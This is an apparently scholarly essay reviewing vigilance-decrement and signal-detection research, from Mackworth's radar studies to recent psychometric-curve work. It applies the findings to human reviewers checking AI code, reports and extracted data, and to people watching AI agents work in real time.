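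People can look straight at a defect and fail to see it. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) give the example of a repeated word in a carefully proofread email, and argue that such failures are of several distinct kinds. A reader who overlooks the repeated word did not stop reading early and would hardly need more evidence to call it a mistake, so spending longer or being more suspicious might not help much.

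## Laboratory experiments on time on task

People also miss more targets the longer they have been looking, even if the targets do not become rarer. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, where "vigilance" means watching over a long period for something that seldom happens. As with rare targets, the cause could be lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses of attention, and researchers have disagreed about it since the early 1960s.

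### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft sometimes failed to notice German submarines on their screens. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he examined the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in the laboratory. Observers watched a pointer like the hand of a clock move in regular steps against a blank white background and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, detections dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

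Mackworth published this result in 1948, and other laboratories found similar declines. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared per hour. Detection rates started at roughly 67% to 85% and fell to between just over 50% and about 75%. These are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals seldom show such smooth declines.

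Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break and feedback on performance could each reduce or eliminate it, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call gives hardly any rest, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity?

Early researchers paid little attention to false alarms. At a symposium in 1961, Donald Broadbent said he had assumed they were guesses, which a simple correction could remove. He now suspected that observers' criterion became stricter during the watch, which would reduce both hits and false alarms.

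Two papers in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested people with sounds and lights and concluded that the criterion became stricter while d′ stayed the same. Klein and Feltmate point out that this evidence is incomplete because hits did not decline in that study. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a continuously moving clock hand that occasionally paused for a moment. They found that d′ fell during the watch, even in a forced-choice version of the task, where the criterion is irrelevant.

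The forced-choice result rules out a stricter criterion as the full explanation, but not lapses in attention. An observer who looked away at the wrong moment has to guess, and more guessing lowers the measured d′. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in the same year, arguing that researchers should study the observer's decision whether to attend to the display.

Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and after each flash people said whether it was one of the slightly brighter ones and whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory again found no sign that d′ fell. They suggested that sensitivity might decline only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor's observers lost sensitivity whether the task was easy (a d′ of 3) or hard (a d′ of 1), and Broadbent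 and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

Further experiments suggested that both sides were right about their own tasks. In 1968 Jane Mackworth compared the two clocks and found that d′ fell over time with the continuous one but not with the jumping one that Norman Mackworth had used. She had already found that people watching for brighter flashes lost sensitivity only when the ordinary flashes came in quick succession. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of displays with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. Over time, d′ stayed the same but the criterion became slightly stricter, especially when larger discs were rare.

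By 1977 John Swets, one of the founders of signal detection theory, had reviewed about 30 more studies, around half of them industrial. The criterion almost always became stricter, and this often explained the entire decline in hits. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%, which is a large loss in practice. If a reviewer's d′ drops from 2 to 1.6 and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the hit rate drops from 64% to 48%.

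### Parasuraman's classification

Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies proposed in 1977 that two features of a task determine whether sensitivity declines. One is whether the observer has to compare each item with a remembered standard (a "successive" task) or is given everything needed for the comparison at once (a "simultaneous" task). The other is the event rate, the number of items per minute, including non-targets. In the studies they reviewed, d′ declined only when people had to remember the standard and a new item arrived at least every 2.5 seconds or so, and not always then. Whether people were watching or listening made no difference.

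In a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman, four groups listened to short sounds for 45 minutes. Two groups heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in some of them, so each sound contained all the information they needed to judge it. The other two heard tones and had to detect slightly louder ones, which they could recognise only by remembering how loud the ordinary tone was. Within each pair, one group heard 15 sounds a minute and the other 30. Targets made up the same share of the sounds at both speeds.

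Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, which suggests that listeners became stricter. Only the group that heard louder tones at the fast rate also lost sensitivity. Parasuraman asked for a confidence rating after every sound, so he could estimate sensitivity from a whole ROC curve rather than from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

This left the possibility that finding a signal in noise is immune to the decline. To test this, people in a second experiment watched a pair of flashing lights. When the target was a dimming of one light, they could compare it with the other, but when both lights dimmed together, they had to remember the usual brightness. Hits fell in both tasks and in a third, where the target was a small circle inside one light, but d′ fell only when both lights dimmed.

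Code review includes both kinds of comparison. An engineer makes a simultaneous comparison when checking a function against a specification open in the next window, and a successive one when checking it against a half-remembered security policy.

### The 1995 meta-analysis

See, Howe, Warm and Dember examined whether Parasuraman's pattern held in later work. Their meta-analysis covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. They distinguished sensory tasks, in which the target is a physical change such as a dimmer light, from cognitive tasks, which use symbols such as digits and letters. A positive effect means sensitivity was lower at the end of the session than at the start.

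| Comparison | Event rate | Material | Conditions | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Slow | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Slow | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | Fast | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | Fast | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Slow | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Slow | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | Fast | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
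| Successive | Fast | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

(The rows account for 136 of the 138 conditions.)

The overall average was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss. See and her colleagues concluded that declining sensitivity was much more widespread than Parasuraman's classification implied. The largest average in the table was for slow sensory tasks with everything in view, where he would have expected no loss, though it comes from only seven conditions.

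Parasuraman's two features still mattered, but their effects depended on whether the material was sensory or symbolic. In a regression, the loss for sensory tasks with a remembered standard rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For symbolic tasks with everything in view, it rose from almost nothing to about 0.5. For the other two combinations, the loss fell slightly as the event rate increased.

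See and her colleagues calculated effects by dividing the change in d′ by a measure of how much that change varied from person to person, which is usually smaller than the spread of d′ itself. An effect of 0.71 therefore does not mean that d′ fell by 0.71. If people's d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.6 at both the start and the end, and the two sets of values have a correlation of 0.7, an effect of 0.71 corresponds to a fall in d′ of about 0.23. The meta-analysis of rare-target experiments could not rule out a loss of roughly that size.

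### When missing false alarms look like lost sensitivity

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the evidence for declining sensitivity in modern experiments was an artefact. Modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that people raise almost no false alarms, and a stricter criterion can then be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht also warn about this problem.

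The size of the error depends on the length of the test. In the earlier example, the observer has a true d′ of 3, and the cut-off rises from 2.5 to 3.0 standard deviations above the average sound item. This lowers hits from 69% to 50% and false alarms from 0.6% to 0.13%. With 50 sound items, d′ seemed to fall by half a standard deviation. With 200, the most likely result is one false alarm before the change and none after it.

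One false alarm among 200 sound items gives a d′ of 3.1. The usual correction replaces the later false-alarm rate of zero with 0.25%, which gives a d′ of 2.8, so sensitivity still seems to have fallen by 0.3. With 2,000 sound items, the observer would raise about 12 false alarms at first and 3 later, and d′ would be 3.0 both times. The log-linear correction also reduces the error in the smaller test, where it gives a d′ of about 2.9 and then 2.8. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles, which likewise found that A′ falsely indicates a loss of sensitivity when the criterion shifts, while a measure with the log-linear correction performs well.

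Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by making false alarms more common. People watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, some of them were lures, names of creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers counted all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become stricter over time. When they compared the targets with only the lures, which had drawn enough false alarms to measure a decline in them, people still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

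Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural problems. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it ignores large parts of the literature, and consider a wholesale rejection of sensitivity losses unwarranted. Mackworth and Taylor, for instance, found their decline in conditions that mostly produced many false alarms. Parasuraman's confidence ratings also gave him more data than a handful of false alarms would have. An experiment on the meanings of words also provides little evidence about whether people become worse at noticing a dimmer light.

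Still, the criticism weakens See and her colleagues' case, because an unknown share of their 138 conditions probably had very few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate recommend redoing this kind of classification with methods that avoid the artefact.

Published averages often don't show whether sensitivity fell or the criterion became stricter. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that d′ fell from 3.88 to 3.22 and c rose from 0.22 to 0.43 over a 40-minute task. Under the equal-variance model, these figures correspond to a hit rate that dropped from about 96% to 88% and a false-alarm rate that stayed between 1.5% and 2.1%. A real loss of sensitivity would produce this pattern, but so would a stricter criterion if most participants made no false alarms to begin with. The correction for zero false alarms would then assign those participants the same false-alarm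 rate at the start and end, so a drop in hits would lower their calculated d′.

### Separating lapses from lost sensitivity

Researchers cannot distinguish lapses from the other two explanations even when observers make many false alarms. Most vigilance tasks add to the difficulty because they ask people to respond only to targets. Giesbrecht points out that the record is then the same whether an observer has decided that there is no target or has stopped responding altogether.

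Researchers have therefore turned to psychometric curves, S-shaped plots of how often people report signals of different strengths. Lapses lower the top of the curve, a stricter criterion shifts it sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults at the beginning and end of a visual task. By the end, participants used a stricter criterion, were less sensitive, and lapsed more often.

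In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023) then applied the method to existing data from 553 people, who had to notice when the middle arrow in a row was higher or lower than usual. An earlier analysis of the data, using A′, had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity. The psychometric curves instead showed an increase in lapses and a stricter criterion. Román-Caballero et al. suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants lost sensitivity because they had to remember a standard, and their memory of it became less exact. In the arrow task, people could compare the middle arrow with the ones beside it. This explanation is close to Parasuraman's distinction, but it attributes the loss to memory rather than perception.

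Later studies by McCarley, Yamani and their colleagues provide less support for any loss of sensitivity. In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023) found decisive evidence that the criterion became stricter and lapses more frequent in an online task, but no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity. In a preregistered replication presented at a conference, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

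In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke a loss of sensitivity. Pairs of marks appeared in flickering visual noise 40 times a minute, and 356 participants reported when the two marks were further apart than a set distance. Judging each pair against a fixed distance at that speed seems to be the kind of task in which Parasuraman expected sensitivity to fall. With time on task, participants became stricter, lapsed more, and guessed "yes" less often when they guessed. The evidence against a loss of sensitivity was decisive. McCarley and his colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had apparently found a loss and concluded that its statistical model was wrong.

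Researchers have also begun to replace curve-fitting with models that simulate how people produce each answer. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement (2025)* takes this approach because the most popular theory, that people run out of mental resources, is only vague and qualitative. In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether the position of a mark came from a narrow or a wide distribution around the same midpoint. In the model, an attentive observer compares the position with one cut-off on each side, while an inattentive observer guesses. Detections fell over the session, and in the model this decline came from a stricter criterion, more lapses of attention and a change in guessing.

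Gyles and colleagues fitted a similar model to a task that is closer to checking content. They asked 180 people to imagine they were monitoring a computer network. Four three-digit numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds. The numbers averaged 490 when the network was normal and 510 during an attack, both with a standard deviation of 20. Attacks made up 20% of the displays. Over 12 minutes, the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change.

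The model's estimate of the lapse rate nevertheless rose from 5% to 7% of displays. People also became slightly better at estimating the average, which offset part of the harm. Their criterion did not change, and Gyles and colleagues think this was because the instructions gave them a number, 500, that they could remember in words. If so, a reviewer's criterion might drift less when they have an explicit written rule for what to flag than when they rely on a feeling that something looks wrong.

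"Lapse" may be a misleading name for what this model measured. The model estimated that people in a lapse pressed the key for an attack 70% of the time at the start and 56% at the end. Someone who had stopped looking would be unlikely to press the key that often, so many of these lapses were probably careless answers.

Other experiments with numbers have produced very different results. In a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, people compared pairs of digits, and at most 2% of the pairs were targets. The hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. In 1984 Warm and colleagues found that detections declined over time when the rule for spotting a target was simple and improved when it was more complex, but a later study did not reproduce the improvement.

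The evidence that people become stricter and lapse more often is much stronger than the evidence that they become less able to tell targets from other items. But a slow loss of that ability might not show up in a twelve-minute session, which is short compared with Parasuraman's 45 minutes or Norman Mackworth's two hours.

### Why performance might decline

Finding that people lapse more or become stricter does not explain why they do so. Three of the main proposals make different predictions.

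| Proposed cause | Expected change during a session | Where the decline should be worst | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental resources run out | Sensitivity falls | Fast, difficult tasks | Rest |
| The mind wanders | Lapses increase | Monotonous tasks | Interest, rewards or feedback |
| People match their flags to the number of targets | The criterion rises, then settles | Tasks in which people first expect too many targets | Correct expectations from the start |

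#### Running out of resources

The resource-depletion theory holds that watching for rare events is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention, which only rest restores. Its supporters point out that performance often declines faster in more demanding tasks and that people feel stressed and tired afterwards. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) argues that vigilance deteriorates rapidly and reliably and that motivation often fails to prevent this. The paper may well be right about the limits of sustained attention even if depletion is the wrong explanation for them.

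The theory's main difficulty is that the psychometric studies seldom find the loss of sensitivity it predicts. Finding a loss would not prove the theory, because the rival resource-control theory can also explain one. According to that theory, people have as much attention at the end of a task as at the beginning, but they gradually lose control over it and more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. If only part of their attention drifts, they still look but less carefully, so their sensitivity should fall.

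#### Mind wandering

On one view, monotony gives people a reason to think about something else. In the opportunity-cost model, a version of this view, people keep weighing the value of the task against other things they could be doing or thinking about. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe two sets of experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the growth of distraction over time. These results are hard to explain if people simply run out of attention.

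Difficult tasks should cause less mind wandering, and so a smaller decline in performance if mind wandering is the cause, whereas the depletion theory predicts a steeper decline. Experiments have found both patterns, and in at least one, people did best with an intermediate load, though this result has not always replicated. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets during a simulated driving task. How performance changed depended on the measure and on how fast the targets came, and Rann and Almor concluded that they needed elements of the overload, underload and opportunity-cost accounts to explain it.

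#### Matching flags to targets

The third proposal is that the decline reflects learning. Observers often begin by expecting too many targets, perhaps because targets were common in the practice session. As they find out how rare targets are, they flag fewer items, until the number they flag roughly equals the number of targets. Psychologists call this probability matching. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for probability matching as a major reason the criterion becomes stricter.

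A shift in criterion could cut the hit rate by more than half without any fatigue, boredom or loss of skill. An observer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion catches 84% of targets and flags 16% of other items. If 1% of items are targets, this observer flags more than 16 items for every target. Reducing that to one flagged item per target requires a cut-off about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for non-targets, where the observer catches only about 32% of targets.

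If this is right, the vigilance decrement is partly the low-prevalence effect observed while people are still adjusting. A flat hit rate is then not necessarily a good sign, because an observer who knew the true prevalence from the beginning would have a hit rate of 32% throughout.

Matching is not the best policy in general, because it ignores how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an observer with a d′ of 2 should catch 58% of these rare targets. The theory also does not explain why a telephone call, which contains no information about how common the targets are, should restore performance, whereas lapses explain this more naturally.

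### Breaks and feedback

Short interruptions can help people sustain their performance on a monitoring task. In 1958 Jenkins had people watch a version of Mackworth's clock while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer of the clock's double jumps and reacted more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both declines.

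A break does not always restore performance fully. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, just over 30 people worked for three ten-minute periods, had a break and worked for ten minutes more. Their sensitivity in the last period was still lower than in the first, and not significantly different from their sensitivity just before the break. These experiments differ too much in their tasks and measures to establish how long a break should be or how often people need one.

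Feedback is a useful test of the depletion theory because it provides no rest. If people run out of attention, feedback might make them try harder throughout, but it should not stop the decline. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested this with 595 students in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Over nine minutes, the students watched for a zero among Ds and backward Ds, each shown for 40 milliseconds. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, when half of the students saw their accuracy for the block and the rest saw only a countdown.

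The hit rate fell by about 13 percentage points over the session without feedback and by only about 2 points with it. The students without feedback declined despite a pause every minute and a half, so such brief pauses were not enough to prevent the decline. In a second, 18-minute experiment with 99 participants, the hit rate fell by about 23 points without feedback and 7 with it. Robison and colleagues also report that feedback reduced the loss of d′. The floor effect may have inflated that loss, because each block contained only 75 non-targets and the researchers replaced a false-alarm rate of zero with 1%, but it cannot explain why the hit rate fell less with feedback.

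In the third experiment, however, with 281 students at a different university, feedback had no detectable effect on overall performance or its decline, and motivation fell equally with and without feedback. These students performed better than the earlier groups, and Robison and colleagues suspected that differences in cognitive ability might explain the discrepancy. Most of other researchers' earlier experiments that they reviewed found that feedback helped, but a few did not.

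Feedback sometimes continues to help after it stops. Teo and colleagues trained soldiers to detect improvised explosive devices, and those who received feedback during training did better in a later test without it, though their performance still declined during the test. Even false feedback has helped in some experiments, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from renewed effort rather than from learning what the targets look like.

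An organisation that reviews AI outputs can easily schedule breaks, but it can give accurate feedback only on outputs whose defects it already knows about.

### Which tasks resemble the review of AI outputs?

Most vigilance experiments differ from the review of long AI outputs in ways that probably make the decline larger in the experiments. The items arrive at a fixed pace and disappear within seconds, so an observer who looks away loses the chance to find the target. An engineer whose mind wanders halfway through a code change can reread it. Broadbent concluded in a 1971 book that detections decline for brief signals but not for ones that stay in view. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite evidence that people do better when they control the pace.

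In self-paced work, reviewers can stop looking at an item by approving it, so a decline might first appear as faster approvals, with more of each output unread. Experiments that fix the time per item cannot detect this. An organisation could look for it by recording how long each review takes, though reviewers may also speed up because practice has made the work easier.

Very few of the studies that See and her colleagues gathered resemble the review of AI outputs. Only four conditions combined symbolic material with a slow event rate. The one in which people had everything in view showed no loss of sensitivity, and the other three, which relied on memory, had an average effect of 0.78. Four conditions are far too few to support a conclusion. Gyles and colleagues also point out that some of the "symbolic" tasks tested eyesight more than understanding. In one, people had to pick out particular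 digits that the experimenters had obscured with visual noise.

The event rate is hard to define for a long document. If each output is one event and takes ten minutes to read, the rate is very low. If each line of code is an event, an engineer who reads 30 lines a minute faces the same rate as Parasuraman's fast groups, although the engineer can slow down. The need for memory is easier to judge. Checking a summary against the source beside it takes little memory, but checking that the tenth chapter of a report is consistent with the second takes a lot. If fading memory of a standard causes some losses, keeping the specification or a written list of rules on screen should help, but none of these experiments tested that with long texts.

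Watching an AI agent work in real time is much more like Mackworth's clock task than reading a finished document is. The agent's actions scroll past at a pace the overseer doesn't control, nearly all of them are harmless, and the overseer responds only when something looks wrong. A missed action may also be impossible to undo. The laboratory findings are therefore a better guide to live monitoring, even though an agent's mistakes are more varied than the clock's double jumps.

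Some researchers doubt that the decline occurs naturally. Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create it by forcing people to monitor something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people in military surveillance also become worse at detecting critical events over time. But they acknowledge that missing a target in the laboratory has almost no consequences, and they cite a study in which mammogram readers' sensitivity did not decline. Someone assigned to approve hundreds of nearly flawless AI outputs a day may be more like Hancock's reluctant observers than a radiologist is.

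## Experiments in which people check AI outputs

Researchers have begun to test people on real or simulated AI outputs whose quality is known in advance. These experiments are closer to real review work than searches for letters or flashing lights, but defects are usually much more common than in ordinary review, and sessions are short. Several also measure hits but not false alarms, so they cannot show whether people missed defects because of low sensitivity or a strict criterion.

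### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting the code. In the last two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants did one task of each kind, saw the results of their three solutions, and then did the other three tasks.

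Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and in 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so these averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

In the easiest task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

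| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed two more defects without following all of these steps.)

So participants failed mainly because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, rather than because they were inactive. This happened in 34 of the 43 failures, often because they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five others they had the evidence but did not see what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

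Participants were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they made better use of them. When they had evidence that exposed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They may have learned what to look for, which would be a gain in sensitivity. They may also have become more suspicious, and so needed less evidence to conclude that an odd result was a bug. One participant, after learning of a failure in the first round, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because its measure of success counts hits but not false alarms, such as needless changes to correct code.

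A visible failure may also make people briefly more alert. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people had the correct task in between.

Another reason for caution is that participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a visible failure gave people a boost that wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 40%, not dropped to 9%. Chance probably explains part of this gap, although the gap remained significant after adjusting for the difficulty of each task.

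### Planted errors in an AI-written report

In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) gave 639 Chinese undergraduates the same AI-generated report of about 1,200 words, with 12 planted errors. Four were fabricated or misattributed citations, four were logical fallacies, and four were conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. An error counted as caught only if the student explained what was wrong. On average, students caught 54% of the errors.

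That average is a poor guide to how well people find AI errors in general, because Fan and Chang adjusted the difficulty of the errors in advance. They aimed for catch rates between 20% and 80% in a pilot and rewrote errors that were much too easy or too hard.

The differences between groups are more informative. Before the test, the students had written four reports under one of four arrangements.

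| Arrangement while writing the reports | Errors caught in the test |
|---|---|
| AI wrote a draft, and the student evaluated and revised it | 61% |
| Student wrote a draft, and AI evaluated it | 53% |
| Student wrote a draft, AI revised it, and the student accepted or rejected each change | 51% |
| No AI | 51% |

If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, an increase in hits from 51% to 61% would correspond to a gain in d′ of about 0.26. Fan and Chang adjusted their analysis for the number of correct passages that each student marked as errors. The students who had practised on whole drafts therefore did not do better simply by marking more of the text, which suggests a gain in sensitivity. The experiment gives no exact d′, because a false-alarm rate is as hard to define for passages in a report as for lines in a program.

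Accepting or rejecting AI edits one at a time, a common way to review them, did not make students any better at finding errors. Fan and Chang suggest this is because the AI has already picked out the passages, so the student judges them without having to search. But the groups also differed in how much AI-written text they read, which could also explain the result.

Students assigned to evaluate the AI's draft sometimes avoided the practice by asking the AI to make the judgement for them, which they did in 28% of their prompts on average. Across the whole sample, students who habitually left judgements to AI caught fewer errors. The share they caught was about 4 percentage points lower for each point on a five-point scale of this habit.

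### Confidence and detection

Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had missed a defect. In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence that their final solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had left a silent defect in place. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.3 versus 4.1 in the first round and 4.2 versus 3.9 in the second. Learning the results of the first round did not significantly reduce their confidence in the second.

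This is a problem for any scheme that relies on reviewers to ask for help when unsure. A second reviewer who was sent every solution with a confidence rating of 3 or less would have seen only 9 of the 43 unresolved defects.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Some of that difference may exist because finding the bug made them feel more thorough. People who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low, so a manager could not use the ratings to tell good reviewers from bad ones.

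Fan and Chang found almost no correlation between the share of errors students caught and how satisfied they were with their own work (r = 0.015). This is weaker evidence about confidence, because nobody asked the students how many errors they thought they had missed.

### Which defects people notice

The type of defect can matter more than anything about the reviewer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers. Each worker saw ten figures and accepted or flagged each one. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

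Participants flagged 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they flagged only 31% of the incorrect figures when noticing the error required understanding the definitions printed below the table. In addition, 79% of participants flagged one figure that was correct. Judging it properly required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity.

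Beck and colleagues do not report d′ or c, but their results allow a rough estimate. Overall accuracy was about 67%. The average rates below assume that each kind of error appeared once among the four wrong figures.

| Figures counted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 67% | 33% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Without the two hardest | 79% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The participants' sensitivity seems poor if two figures are included and fairly good if they are left out. On those two, participants flagged the correct figure much more often than the wrong one. Changing their criterion could not have helped, because they had misunderstood what a correct answer was.

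People also find it harder to notice what an AI has left out than what it has wrongly included. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked people whether each picture contained a T among nine or ten Ls. A simulated AI drew a box around whatever it identified as a T. It could raise a false alarm by boxing an L in a picture without a T, or miss a T by drawing no box.

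The 208 participants in one experiment recognised nearly all of the AI's false alarms when the AI made many errors. But they found fewer than 70% of the Ts that the AI had missed, however accurate it was overall. People without AI help in another experiment found about 74% of the Ts, so the lack of a box around a T seems to have made participants less likely to find it than if they had been working alone.

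People can check a false alarm by looking at the one letter in the box, but they have to search the whole picture to find a miss. Invented and omitted facts in a summary differ in much the same way. Instructions could partly make up for the difficulty of finding misses. When Matzen and colleagues told people that pictures without a T mattered most and that they should classify those correctly whatever the AI indicated, people found more of the Ts that the AI had missed.

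Matzen and colleagues also calculated d′ and c, but these values describe how people told pictures with a T from pictures without one. A person can do that well by following a good AI, so the values do not measure how well people notice the AI's errors.

### Knowledge, training and time

Knowledge of the subject seems to raise sensitivity. In the coding experiment, Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These figures count only hits. Benk and Miller measured both hits and false alarms when 290 people judged whether a set of words shared a theme. Knowledge of the task predicted d′ but had no effect on the criterion.

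Training can have the same effect. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session that taught analysts to spot telltale flaws in AI-generated images. Their d′ rose by 0.36. They also became slightly more inclined to call images AI-generated (c fell by 0.12), but that shift could easily have been chance. It was small even though 50 of the 57 training images were AI-generated, which might have led people to expect mostly fakes.

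Participants had to tell AI-generated images from real ones, so every AI-generated image counted as a signal, whatever its quality. If training produced the same gain in a reviewer of AI outputs who started with a d′ of 2, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the hit rate would rise from 64% to 76%.

The evidence that spending more time raises sensitivity is weaker. Participants in the coding experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But those who found a defect then had to fix it, which accounts for some of the extra time.

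In the emissions experiment, people who took longer flagged more of the wrong figures but also more of the correct ones, which seems partly to reflect a looser criterion. They were somewhat more accurate once Beck and colleagues controlled for their other characteristics, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

Benk and Miller also found no significant benefit from extra time. One of their interfaces gave no recommendation and let people explore the evidence themselves. Its users took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received a plain recommendation, but their d′ was not significantly higher. Extra time probably helps only if people use it to look at something that distinguishes a defective output from a sound one.

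### The cost of flagging

Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to mark figures they thought were incorrect, and the other half to also type the correct values. The extra work led the second group to flag fewer of the wrong figures and fewer of the correct ones.

A stricter criterion would produce this result, and signal detection theory predicts such a shift because every flag requires extra typing. Lapses, in which people accept figures unread, would also reduce both kinds of flag, but they would have lowered accuracy because people would have lost more hits than they avoided false alarms. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and there was no difference after adjustment for other characteristics.

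Many review systems also make rejecting an output more work than approving it. An engineer who rejects a code change may have to write an explanation or supply a fix, whereas approval takes one click. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the outputs and another correct the flagged ones.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It rewarded correct decisions whether or not people flagged the output, so it gave them no particular reason to flag more or less. It could have encouraged more care, but Beck and colleagues suspect that participants were already trying hard, or that the bonus was too small or too unlikely to motivate them.

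### Attitudes and source labels

A week before the emissions experiment, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes flagged more figures, both wrong and correct, and were more accurate overall.

This result does not show that sceptics are better at telling good outputs from bad ones. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so people who flagged freely had an advantage. At that prevalence, with a d′ of 0.9 and both kinds of error counting equally, the best criterion is about −0.3, which favours flagging. If sceptics differed only in their criterion, they could easily be more accurate than others here but less accurate where 1% of outputs are defective.

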